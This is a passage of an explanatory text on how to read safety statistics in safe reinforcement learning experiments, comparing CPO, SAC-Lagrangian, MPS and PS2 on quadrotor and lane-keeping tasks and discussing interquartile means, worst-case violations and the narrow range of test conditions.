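The share of safe episodes counts all 10,000 episodes equally, so it includes bad runs that an interquartile mean can trim away. CPO's interquartile mean is 83.3%, while 70.0% of all its episodes were safe. Seven runs with only safe episodes and three with none would produce exactly these figures, if the calculation drops two runs from each end. The standard error of the 70% would then be about 15 points if each run counts as one observation, and less than half a point if the episodes are pooled.

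The interquartile mean can also be lower than the share of all episodes that were safe. On a second task, in which a wheeled robot has to stay in its lane, SAC-Lagrangian was safe in 30.0% of all episodes but had an interquartile mean of 16.7%. Three completely safe runs and seven completely unsafe ones would give these figures.

CPO's worst run produced an agent that broke the ceiling in every episode, but a reader who saw only the interquartile mean might expect a new CPO agent to be safe in about five out of six episodes. SAC with a large penalty had an interquartile mean of 100%, but its worst agent was unsafe in about two episodes in 1,000. A 100-episode test of that agent would have found no unsafe episodes 82% of the time.

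The share of safe episodes does not reflect severity, so Yun and colleagues also report the largest violation across all episodes. This matters most for MPS in the lane task. MPS switches to a recovery policy when it predicts danger, and it was safe in 97.8% of those episodes. The largest violation in each episode averaged only 4 millimetres because most episodes had none, but in the worst episode the robot was 67 centimetres out of its lane. This overall maximum depends on a single episode and tends to grow with more testing, so it can be compared only between methods that were tested for the same length of time.

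The position error shows when an agent is safe only because it hardly attempts the manoeuvre. MPS and PS2 are equally safe under the ceiling, but PS2 follows the path much more closely. In a separate test of one trained PS2 agent, Yun and colleagues switched off the step that corrects its actions, and the agent broke the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. Its safety therefore comes from the correction, and the agent has not learned to avoid the ceiling by itself.

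PS2 had no violations in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 for each of ten trained agents. This puts an upper bound of 0.30% on each agent's violation rate per episode, but ten clean training runs on their own would allow up to a 25.9% chance that the next run is bad. The theorem is stronger evidence about a new run than the test, which mainly checks that the software and the model satisfy the theorem's conditions in the simulator.

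The 1,000 episodes also cover a narrow range of situations. Every quadrotor episode starts within about 10 centimetres of the same point, and only from states where the backup policy works. The trained agents choose their actions without randomness, so the episodes of one run nearly repeat the same flight. This probably explains why several runs seem to be either safe every time or unsafe every time. The 0.30% bound applies only to flights that start this way, and flights with gusts of wind or other starting positions would need separate tests.

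In another experiment, with a ceiling and two walls, Yun and colleagues trained the backup policy once and used it in all ten runs. PS2 was again safe in every episode. But the runs differed only in the second stage of training, so they provide no evidence about how often training a new backup policy would produce a worse one.
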